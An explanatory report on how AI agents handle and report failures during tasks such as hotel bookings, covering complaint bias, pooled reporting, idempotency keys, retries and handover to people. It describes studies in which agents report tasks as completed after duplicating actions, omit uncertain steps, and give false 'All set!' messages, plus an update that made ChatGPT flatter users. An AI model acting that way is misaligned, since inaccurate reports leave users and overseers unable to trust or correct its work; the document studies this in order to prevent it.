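For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 regular users of AI companions, a few of whom had tried to report harmful experiences. One had filed a disability rights complaint against OpenAI and said the company had ignored it for more than a month. Another said a lead developer responded to complaints by suggesting users had caused the behaviour themselves. This participant also said the company deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. A third got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator,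 who suggested the user had probably tried to get around the safety rules.

The researchers recruited participants from Reddit communities and took their accounts as given, so the interviews can't show how often companies ignore complaints or why. A user whose complaint gets no answer has to guess the reason, much as they would if an assistant didn't reply. The company may never have received the complaint, may still be investigating or may have decided not to respond. Users who assume the company decided not to respond have less reason to report the next problem. Deleting public complaints can do further harm, because other users may keep thinking that they are the only ones affected or that they are at fault.

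### Why do complaint counts mislead?

Suppose an agent fails 1,600 times in a month, and users report one in 16 visible failures and one in 160 silent ones, as in the earlier illustration. An update then turns half the visible failures into false successes.

| | Visible failures | Silent failures | Reports of visible failures | Reports of silent failures | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1,280 | 320 | 80 | 2 | 82 |
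| After the update | 640 | 960 | 40 | 6 | 46 |

After the update, the agent fails just as often, but users notice fewer of its failures and reports fall by 44%. Visible failures now make up 40% of all failures but 87% of reports. A developer who judged the update by the number of reports would probably call it a success.

Silent failures could instead be reported more often than visible ones, because someone who misses a flight has more reason to complain than someone who sees an error message and tries again. But for reporting rates to be equal in this example, people who noticed a silent failure would have to be ten times as likely to report it as people who noticed a visible one.

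Public posts have similar biases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) acknowledges that the accounts of AI misbehaviour it collected from the social network X probably favour dramatic incidents seen by technically literate users. Confidentiality may also prevent professional developers from sharing what they saw.

### Can many reports reveal what one user can't?

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI system report experiences that seemed wrong, and that an organisation combine these reports over time and act on any patterns. The organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator. The researchers know of no such public scheme in mainstream use for AI.

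One model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots and others about safety problems. Another is VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. VAERS analysts look for problems that occur unusually often after a particular vaccine, so people can report a problem without knowing its cause. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, individual doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. No single case could have shown who was most at risk, but later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the raised risk was mainly in younger men.

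Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. The bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. This may help the customer, but it focuses on individual cases. Academics have still found worrying patterns in the same data.

A similar scheme for agents could reveal faults that users mistake for their own errors. Suppose an agent makes 200,000 flight changes a week, and travellers usually report about 40 tickets with the wrong date. The weekly count would typically vary by about six (the square root of 40) by chance. If 90 reports came in the week after an update, something would almost certainly have changed, even if every traveller suspected they had mistyped the date.

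To interpret the rise, analysts would need to know how many flights the agent had changed, which version of the agent was running, and details such as the airline and the traveller's language. They would also have to rule out a change in reporting, since a news story about wrong tickets could double the number of reports without any new fault. Travellers would need to be able to report a bad outcome without proving that the agent caused it.

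Other people can sometimes report a problem that the user may not recognise, such as a delusion. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental health harm linked to chatbots, some of them from family members, friends or partners. The researchers judged that 102 of the accounts described delusional beliefs. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that a scheme could accept reports from people close to the user.

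Pooling reports doesn't help to find a failure if nobody notices its effects. If an agent leaves an important clause out of a contract summary and no one reads the contract, no one will report the omission. To find such failures, the organisation would also have to check a random sample of tasks that nobody had complained about.

Reports also have to lead to action. In April 2025, users posted many examples of ChatGPT flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas after an update, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that the problem got attention partly because it affected many people and made for memorable posts. A fault that changes one booking in a thousand affects few people and doesn't make for memorable posts. The developer is best placed to find such a fault because it has the logs and can change the system, but it may prefer not to publish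 what it finds. An outside body could publish, but without the total number of bookings it couldn't tell whether 90 wrong tickets meant that the agent had got worse or that people had made more bookings that week.

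## What should an agent say and do when it fails mid-task?

By the time a traveller reports a missing hotel room, it may be too late to find another. The agent's response when a task fails can therefore matter far more than the complaint that follows.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon, two nights in a hotel and a transfer from the airport. The agent pays £180 for the flight, then tries to book a £240 room on the hotel's site. The site stops responding, and the agent can't tell whether the booking went through. One possible response is to carry on and book the transfer before replying to the traveller.

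| Response | What the traveller may believe | What they may do | If the hotel made the booking | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The agent is still working, or has crashed | Wait, then start again | Two flights, two rooms | Two flights, one room |
| "Something went wrong." | The whole trip failed | Ask again straight away | Two flights, two rooms | Two flights, one room |
| "All set!" | Everything is ready | Stop thinking about it | One flight, one room | One flight, no room |
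| A full report | The flight is certain but the room isn't | Wait while the agent checks | One flight, one room | One flight, and time to find a room |

The beliefs and actions in the table are guesses, though they fit how people have reacted to vague errors and false successes in other settings. The vague message is true, but it could lead the traveller to spend £420 on a second flight and room. "All set!" does no harm if the hotel made the booking, and it may well have. If it didn't, the traveller has no reason to check and may not find out until they reach the front desk.

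### What belongs in a full report?

A full report might read: "I've booked your flight to Lisbon on 12 May for £180. I haven't booked the airport transfer. I don't know whether you have a hotel room, because the hotel site stopped responding after I sent the booking. It may have charged your card £240. If you book the room again now, you could pay twice. I'll keep checking until 3.30 p.m. Shall I book the transfer now, or wait until we know about the room?"

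Each part helps to prevent a particular mistake.

| Part of the report | Mistake it could prevent | Basis for including it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Buying the flight again | Judgement |
| What it didn't do | Landing with no transfer | Judgement |
| What is unknown | Treating the room as certain, or as lost | Tests of models |
| What money or data changed | Overlooking a £240 charge | Judgement |
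| The cause, if known | Replacing a card that works | Experiments with users, with mixed results |
| Whether a retry is safe | Paying for two rooms | Tests of models |
| The next choice | Giving up, or starting again | An experiment on users' preferences |

The report treats the transfer and the room differently because only one is safe to book now. A list of "completed" and "not completed" steps wouldn't show that.

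The evidence for these parts is uneven. People preferred a list of options when an older chatbot misunderstood them, but that experiment involved no payments. Explaining a fault sometimes helped people's trust recover and sometimes made no difference. No experiment seems to have tested a complete report of this kind on users, so the case for combining the parts rests on judgement.

Tests of models mainly show how often agents fail to disclose what they don't know. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran agents through 25,930 simulated tasks, such as billing customers and sending announcements, while injecting time-outs and other faults. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs repeated an action that should have happened once. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs. In 80%, it also listed no uncertain actions, although the final report had a place for them.

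Giving a model a field to fill in is therefore not always enough, even though a status line made another model much more honest about failed lookups. A safer design would have ordinary software record every request that got no reply and add that record to the report automatically. The software could also copy prices and confirmation numbers from the payment record instead of relying on the model to reproduce them. This recommendation is a judgement, but it addresses the omission that Li found.

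### Why can a retry charge twice?

A time-out shows only that no reply arrived in time. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities that can look identical to an agent: the request may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have succeeded without yet showing up in a lookup. If the agent is booking a room, retrying could leave the traveller with two rooms, and not retrying could leave them with none.

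| Agent's next step | First request failed | Still running | Succeeded, not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary second request | 1 room | 2 rooms | 2 rooms |
| Doesn't retry | No room | 1 room | 1 room |
| Repeats the request with its original key | 1 room | 1 room | 1 room |

The key in the last row is a unique code that the agent's software creates before the first attempt and sends with the booking. If the agent retries, it sends the same code. A hotel site that has already processed a request with that code returns the first result instead of booking again. Engineers call the code an idempotency key, because an idempotent action has the same effect whether it happens once or several times.

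A key prevents a duplicate payment only if the hotel site supports keys and the agent follows the site's rules. The payment company Stripe rejects a reused key if the details of the request have changed, according to *Idempotent requests*, its documentation for programmers. Stripe may also delete keys once they are 24 hours old, after which the same key would start a new payment. An agent that resumes the task two days later therefore can't assume that the old key will still prevent a second charge.

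Expedia Group's *Handling booking requests* tells partner companies to resend a failed hotel booking request with its original reference ID, to prevent accidental duplicates. The resent request can return an error stating that a booking already exists under that reference. After a time-out, this error would mean that the first request had worked, but an agent that treated every error as a failure might tell the traveller that they had no room.

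Tests of models strongly support the use of keys. In Li's simulations, offering keys for every action that could create a duplicate cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents that repeated a delayed request with its original key created no duplicates in 432 attempts. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 repeats created a duplicate, because a key added later can't protect a request that the agent has already sent.

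Keys don't prevent duplicates if the service ignores them. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 business workflows in which the service acted but its confirmation got lost. Simple retries created duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding keys eliminated duplicates in the three workflows whose services tracked them. In five others, which had no protection of any kind, every trial produced a duplicate with or without keys. The models are weak by current standards, but a stronger model couldn't make a service recognise keys either.

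The agent's software should attach the key itself, because some models choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid key was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. Luna's mistake is understandable, since the second label suggests that the key is for recovery, but the traveller would still risk paying twice.

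The automatic retries built into many software kits also need these keys. In Li's tests, automatic retries without them reduced the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### Can the agent just check first?

If the hotel site doesn't accept keys, the agent can look for the booking before it tries again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) recommend this as a fallback in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, but note that duplicates remain possible.

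Strong models already check well in simple cases. In Li's main experiment, the six strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs when the service had completed the action but its reply was missing. They created one in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress, because they looked for the action, found nothing and repeated it before the original went through.

Li proves that careful checking can't remove this risk. Suppose an agent always gets the room within ten minutes if its first request failed, which means sending a second request within that time. If the first request hasn't failed but will take 20 minutes, every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result as if it had failed. The agent therefore sends the second request, and the traveller gets two rooms. The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can take, or if the site recognises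 keys.

Waiting works well when the maximum delay is short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents required to wait two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the figure was only 84% even with an hour's wait. With keys and no enforced wait, it was 92%.

### How long can the agent stay quiet?

Booking companies know how long their own systems take, so agents can use their figures to set time limits. Expedia Group's *Common error responses* states that most hotel bookings go through within 13 to 30 seconds, though some take up to 90. If no reply has arrived after 120 seconds, none will, but the booking may still exist. Partners can look it up by reference ID and email address. A "not found" result in the first 90 seconds isn't final, and partners can keep checking for 30 minutes before calling Expedia's support staff.

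An agent that books through this system could keep to the following schedule.

| Time since the request | What the agent tells the traveller |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | "I've bought your flight and I'm booking the hotel now." |
| 30 seconds | "The hotel is taking longer than usual. Please don't book it yourself yet." |
| 2 minutes | The full report |
| 30 minutes | What the last check found, and who will deal with it |

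Expedia's figures come from running a booking service, but the timing of the agent's messages is a judgement. The first message comes around when people's attention starts to drift, and the second should arrive before an impatient traveller opens the hotel's website. A site with different booking times would need a different schedule. In user experiments, regular updates made waits feel shorter, but these experiments haven't tested deadlines for reporting a failure.

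The timer should run in software separate from the agent, because a model waiting for the hotel site may be unable to send anything, and a crashed agent can't report the crash. This is also a judgement, though it follows fairly directly from how agents work.

### What should the agent confirm before it reports success?

The agent should not tell the traveller that they have a room until it has found a confirmation with the right hotel, dates and price. Tests of models suggest that software should enforce this rule, because agents often ignore warnings.

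In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents to count catalogue records through a faulty service that returned plausible wrong numbers. Separate software tested each result, for example by checking whether the records that met a condition and those that didn't added up to the total. The researchers then compared ways of acting on a failed test across seven open-weight models.

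| What the software did | Wrong answers when the service was faulty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% |
| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the suspect number | 1.7% |

Withholding the number also worked with three stronger models, cutting wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. These were counting tasks with a fault the software could detect, so the figures may not carry over to hotel bookings. A booking site also needs a different test, such as whether the lookup returns a confirmation number. But the results suggest the software should both remind the agent to be careful and block "All set!" when the confirmation number is missing.

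### Saving and undoing work

After each step, the agent should save what it has done, including confirmation numbers, prices and keys. If it crashes after buying the flight, it can then continue with the hotel booking without buying the flight again. It should save the hotel's key before sending the request, because a crash right after sending could otherwise lose the only code that makes a retry safe. These are judgements based on ordinary software practice.

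An agent's log shows that it sent a request, but not whether the service acted on it. Sah and colleagues tested a method that logged every action but had no way to query the service. It created duplicates in 52% of trials, almost as often as simple retries did.

Undoing steps is harder than saving them. If the agent has booked a flight and then finds that the hotel is full, it might cancel the flight, but the airline may charge a fee, and the traveller may prefer another hotel. The agent should ask before it cancels anything that costs money. A cancellation can also time out, and Expedia tells partners to wait 90 seconds and look up the booking before they try to cancel again.

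It is often better to order the steps so that a failure leaves less to undo. The agent could first reserve a room with free cancellation, then buy the non-refundable flight. If the flight purchase failed, the traveller could cancel the room without paying. This is a judgement, and the order doesn't suit every trip, because the cheap flight might sell out in the meantime.

Agents can't yet decide reliably which actions need the most care. In Li's tests, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the tests showed no sign that agents were more careful when they couldn't undo a mistake. Developers should therefore mark irreversible actions in advance and have the software require approval for them.

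### When should a person take over?

If the agent has run all its checks and still can't tell whether the room is booked, it should pass the problem to someone who can find out, such as Expedia's support staff, the hotel's front desk or the traveller. It should include the reference ID, the time of the request, the amount and the results of its checks, so that the person doesn't start from scratch or accidentally make a second booking.

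Tests of models give some support for this. When a service in Li's simulation offered no lookup of past actions, the strongest models usually asked a human operator and created duplicates in 13% of runs where the first action had taken effect. When a lookup existed, they mostly relied on it and created duplicates in about 30% of such runs. A lookup that omits unfinished requests can therefore do more harm than no lookup if the agent relies on it instead of asking for help.

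A promise of extra safety can also lead to more duplicate requests. In one test, GPT-6 Sol received a message that the software would check before allowing any repeat. When requests were still in progress, the model asked for help in 3% of runs, down from 12%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the software couldn't detect unfinished requests either.

The simulated operator always knew the truth and normally answered within 15 minutes, but a real hotel might not answer the phone until morning. The agent should therefore tell the traveller when to expect a reply and what it will do if none comes, such as booking a room elsewhere with free cancellation. These tests had no users, so experiments with users are needed to find out how people respond to such a handover.

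### How far does published guidance go?

Microsoft's guidance on AI failures has been tested the most. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines. When the system is wrong, it should be easy to dismiss or correct, and users should be able to find out why it acted as it did. If it is unsure of the user's goal, it should ask or do less. An earlier draft had a separate guideline on handing over to a person, but the team found few examples of this in products and merged it into the advice on doing less. That made sense for the email filters and photo organisers they examined, but an agent that may have charged someone £240 probably needs an explicit rule for when to hand over to a person.

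To test Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction, 49 design practitioners looked for examples and violations of them in 20 products. The test showed that designers could understand and apply the guidelines, but not that following them helps users recover from failures. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, later asked 1,300 people to compare fictional office products that followed a guideline with ones that broke it. Most of the guidelines affected people's preferences and impressions. But participants only read descriptions, and the researchers deliberately left out high-stakes products, so applying the guidelines to agents that spend money goes beyond this evidence. Microsoft also warns, in *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, against using them as a simple checklist.

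Google PAIR's *Errors + graceful failure*, a worksheet from the company's People + AI Guidebook, is more of a method for design teams. It asks them to collect examples of errors and sort them by type and by how much is at stake for the user. Sorting by stakes is useful for the trip, because a time-out while the agent reads hotel reviews matters much less than one during payment. The guidebook also advises giving users a way forward after a failure, which supports ending the agent's report with a choice. But a team can follow the method carefully and still write a message that travellers misunderstand, so it would need to test the message too.

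The June 2026 principles by Zhu and colleagues deal with agents directly, but parts of them rest on narrow evidence. The principle that users and agents should share the work of repair comes mainly from one study of chatbots that didn't understand people's wording. Participants preferred both sides to adapt. A traveller can't recover a lost hotel confirmation by rewording the request, so the agent has to do most of the repair in that case.

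Zhu and colleagues also recommend matching the recovery to the kind of failure, and cite a finding that failures to act damage trust less than wrong actions do. Trust isn't a good measure of harm, though. Failing to book a hotel room could be worse for the traveller than making a duplicate booking they can cancel.

Many of the studies behind the principles predate agents built on language models. Zhu and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the principles concern the relationship between people and agents rather than the technology. That is plausible for apologies, but less so for payments that may or may not have gone through, because many of the older chatbots couldn't make payments. Three evaluators also rated how well nine current products followed the principles, but the ratings don't show whether users benefited.

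Neither Microsoft's 18 guidelines nor Zhu's 14 principles include advice to report that an action's outcome is unknown or to warn the user about an unsafe retry. This may be because such guidance concentrates on what is distinctive about AI. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) contrasts the rule-based errors of ordinary software with the less predictable errors of AI systems. In the failed trip, the time-out is an ordinary software fault with a well-known remedy, while a false "All set!" is an AI error. If designers prepare only for AI errors, a retry after the time-out could still charge the traveller twice.

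### What does a full report cost?

The full report is longer than "Something went wrong," so a busy traveller may skip the warning about booking again. The agent could put the essentials first: "Flight booked. Hotel not confirmed. Please don't rebook yet." The prices, cause and reference numbers could follow. This order is a judgement, and a user test should measure what people do next as well as which version they prefer.

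A company can also lose customers if its agent is frank about failures. Users gave honest refusals low ratings even when the assistant explained them, and an agent that reports its failures may look worse than one that hides them. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which people responded better to an apology from an AI agent than to one from a person when the cause was technical or external, but worse when the agent's side was at fault. An agent should blame the hotel site only if it knows that the site caused the problem, however tempting it is to blame someone else.

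Caution also leaves more tasks unanswered. Dip and colleagues estimated that if a quarter of tasks met a fault, agents using their software, which withholds suspect results, would answer 67% of tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong. Without it, about a quarter of the answers would be wrong. Withholding answers makes sense when a mistake would leave someone without a room for the night, but perhaps not when they are only comparing hotel prices.

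Early warnings help travellers act in time, but many will be false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 hotel requests get no reply, and of the other 980, 10% take more than 30 seconds and 1% take more than 90. A warning at 30 seconds would reach 118 travellers, 98 of whom would soon have had a normal confirmation. A warning at 90 seconds would reach about 30, 20 of whom would have a real problem. The agent can therefore send a calm update at 30 seconds and wait until 90 seconds to send a warning. An earlier warning may be worth the extra worry if the last room in town is about to sell out.

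### A driver and a clinician

Suppose the traveller is driving to the airport when the hotel site times out. They can't safely read a report or compare hotels, and they mainly need to know whether to keep driving. The agent could say aloud, "I've booked your flight, so you can keep driving to the airport. I'm still checking the hotel, and you don't need to do anything now." It can send the full report to their phone for them to read after parking.

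If a decision can't wait, the agent should ask the driver one yes-or-no question, such as "Shall I hold another room that you can cancel for free?" Silence shouldn't count as a yes, because the driver may be dealing with traffic. Experiments suggest that people like spoken updates in a simulated car and dislike interruptions that aren't urgent. The wording and the yes-or-no rule are judgements that would need testing for distraction as well as satisfaction.

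For a clinician, the same kind of failure could harm a patient. Suppose an agent orders a blood test, then sends a prescription to the hospital pharmacy, whose system times out. The patient could get a double dose if the agent resends the prescription without checking, or miss a dose if it does nothing. The agent might write, "I've ordered Maria Lopez's blood test. I also sent a prescription for amoxicillin 500 mg to the pharmacy at 14:05, but I can't confirm that they received it. The order may already be active, so please don't reorder it until the pharmacy has checked. The next dose is due at 16:00."

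This version identifies the patient, drug and dose because a clinician may be looking after many people. It also gives the time of the next dose, which sets the deadline for handing over. The agent should alert a pharmacist well before 16:00, even if its own checks are still running, and the patient's record should show the order as unconfirmed so that the next shift can see it. These recommendations are judgements. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues left healthcare out of their surveys because mistakes there can cause extreme harm, and they argued that experts, rather than consumers, should evaluate such products.
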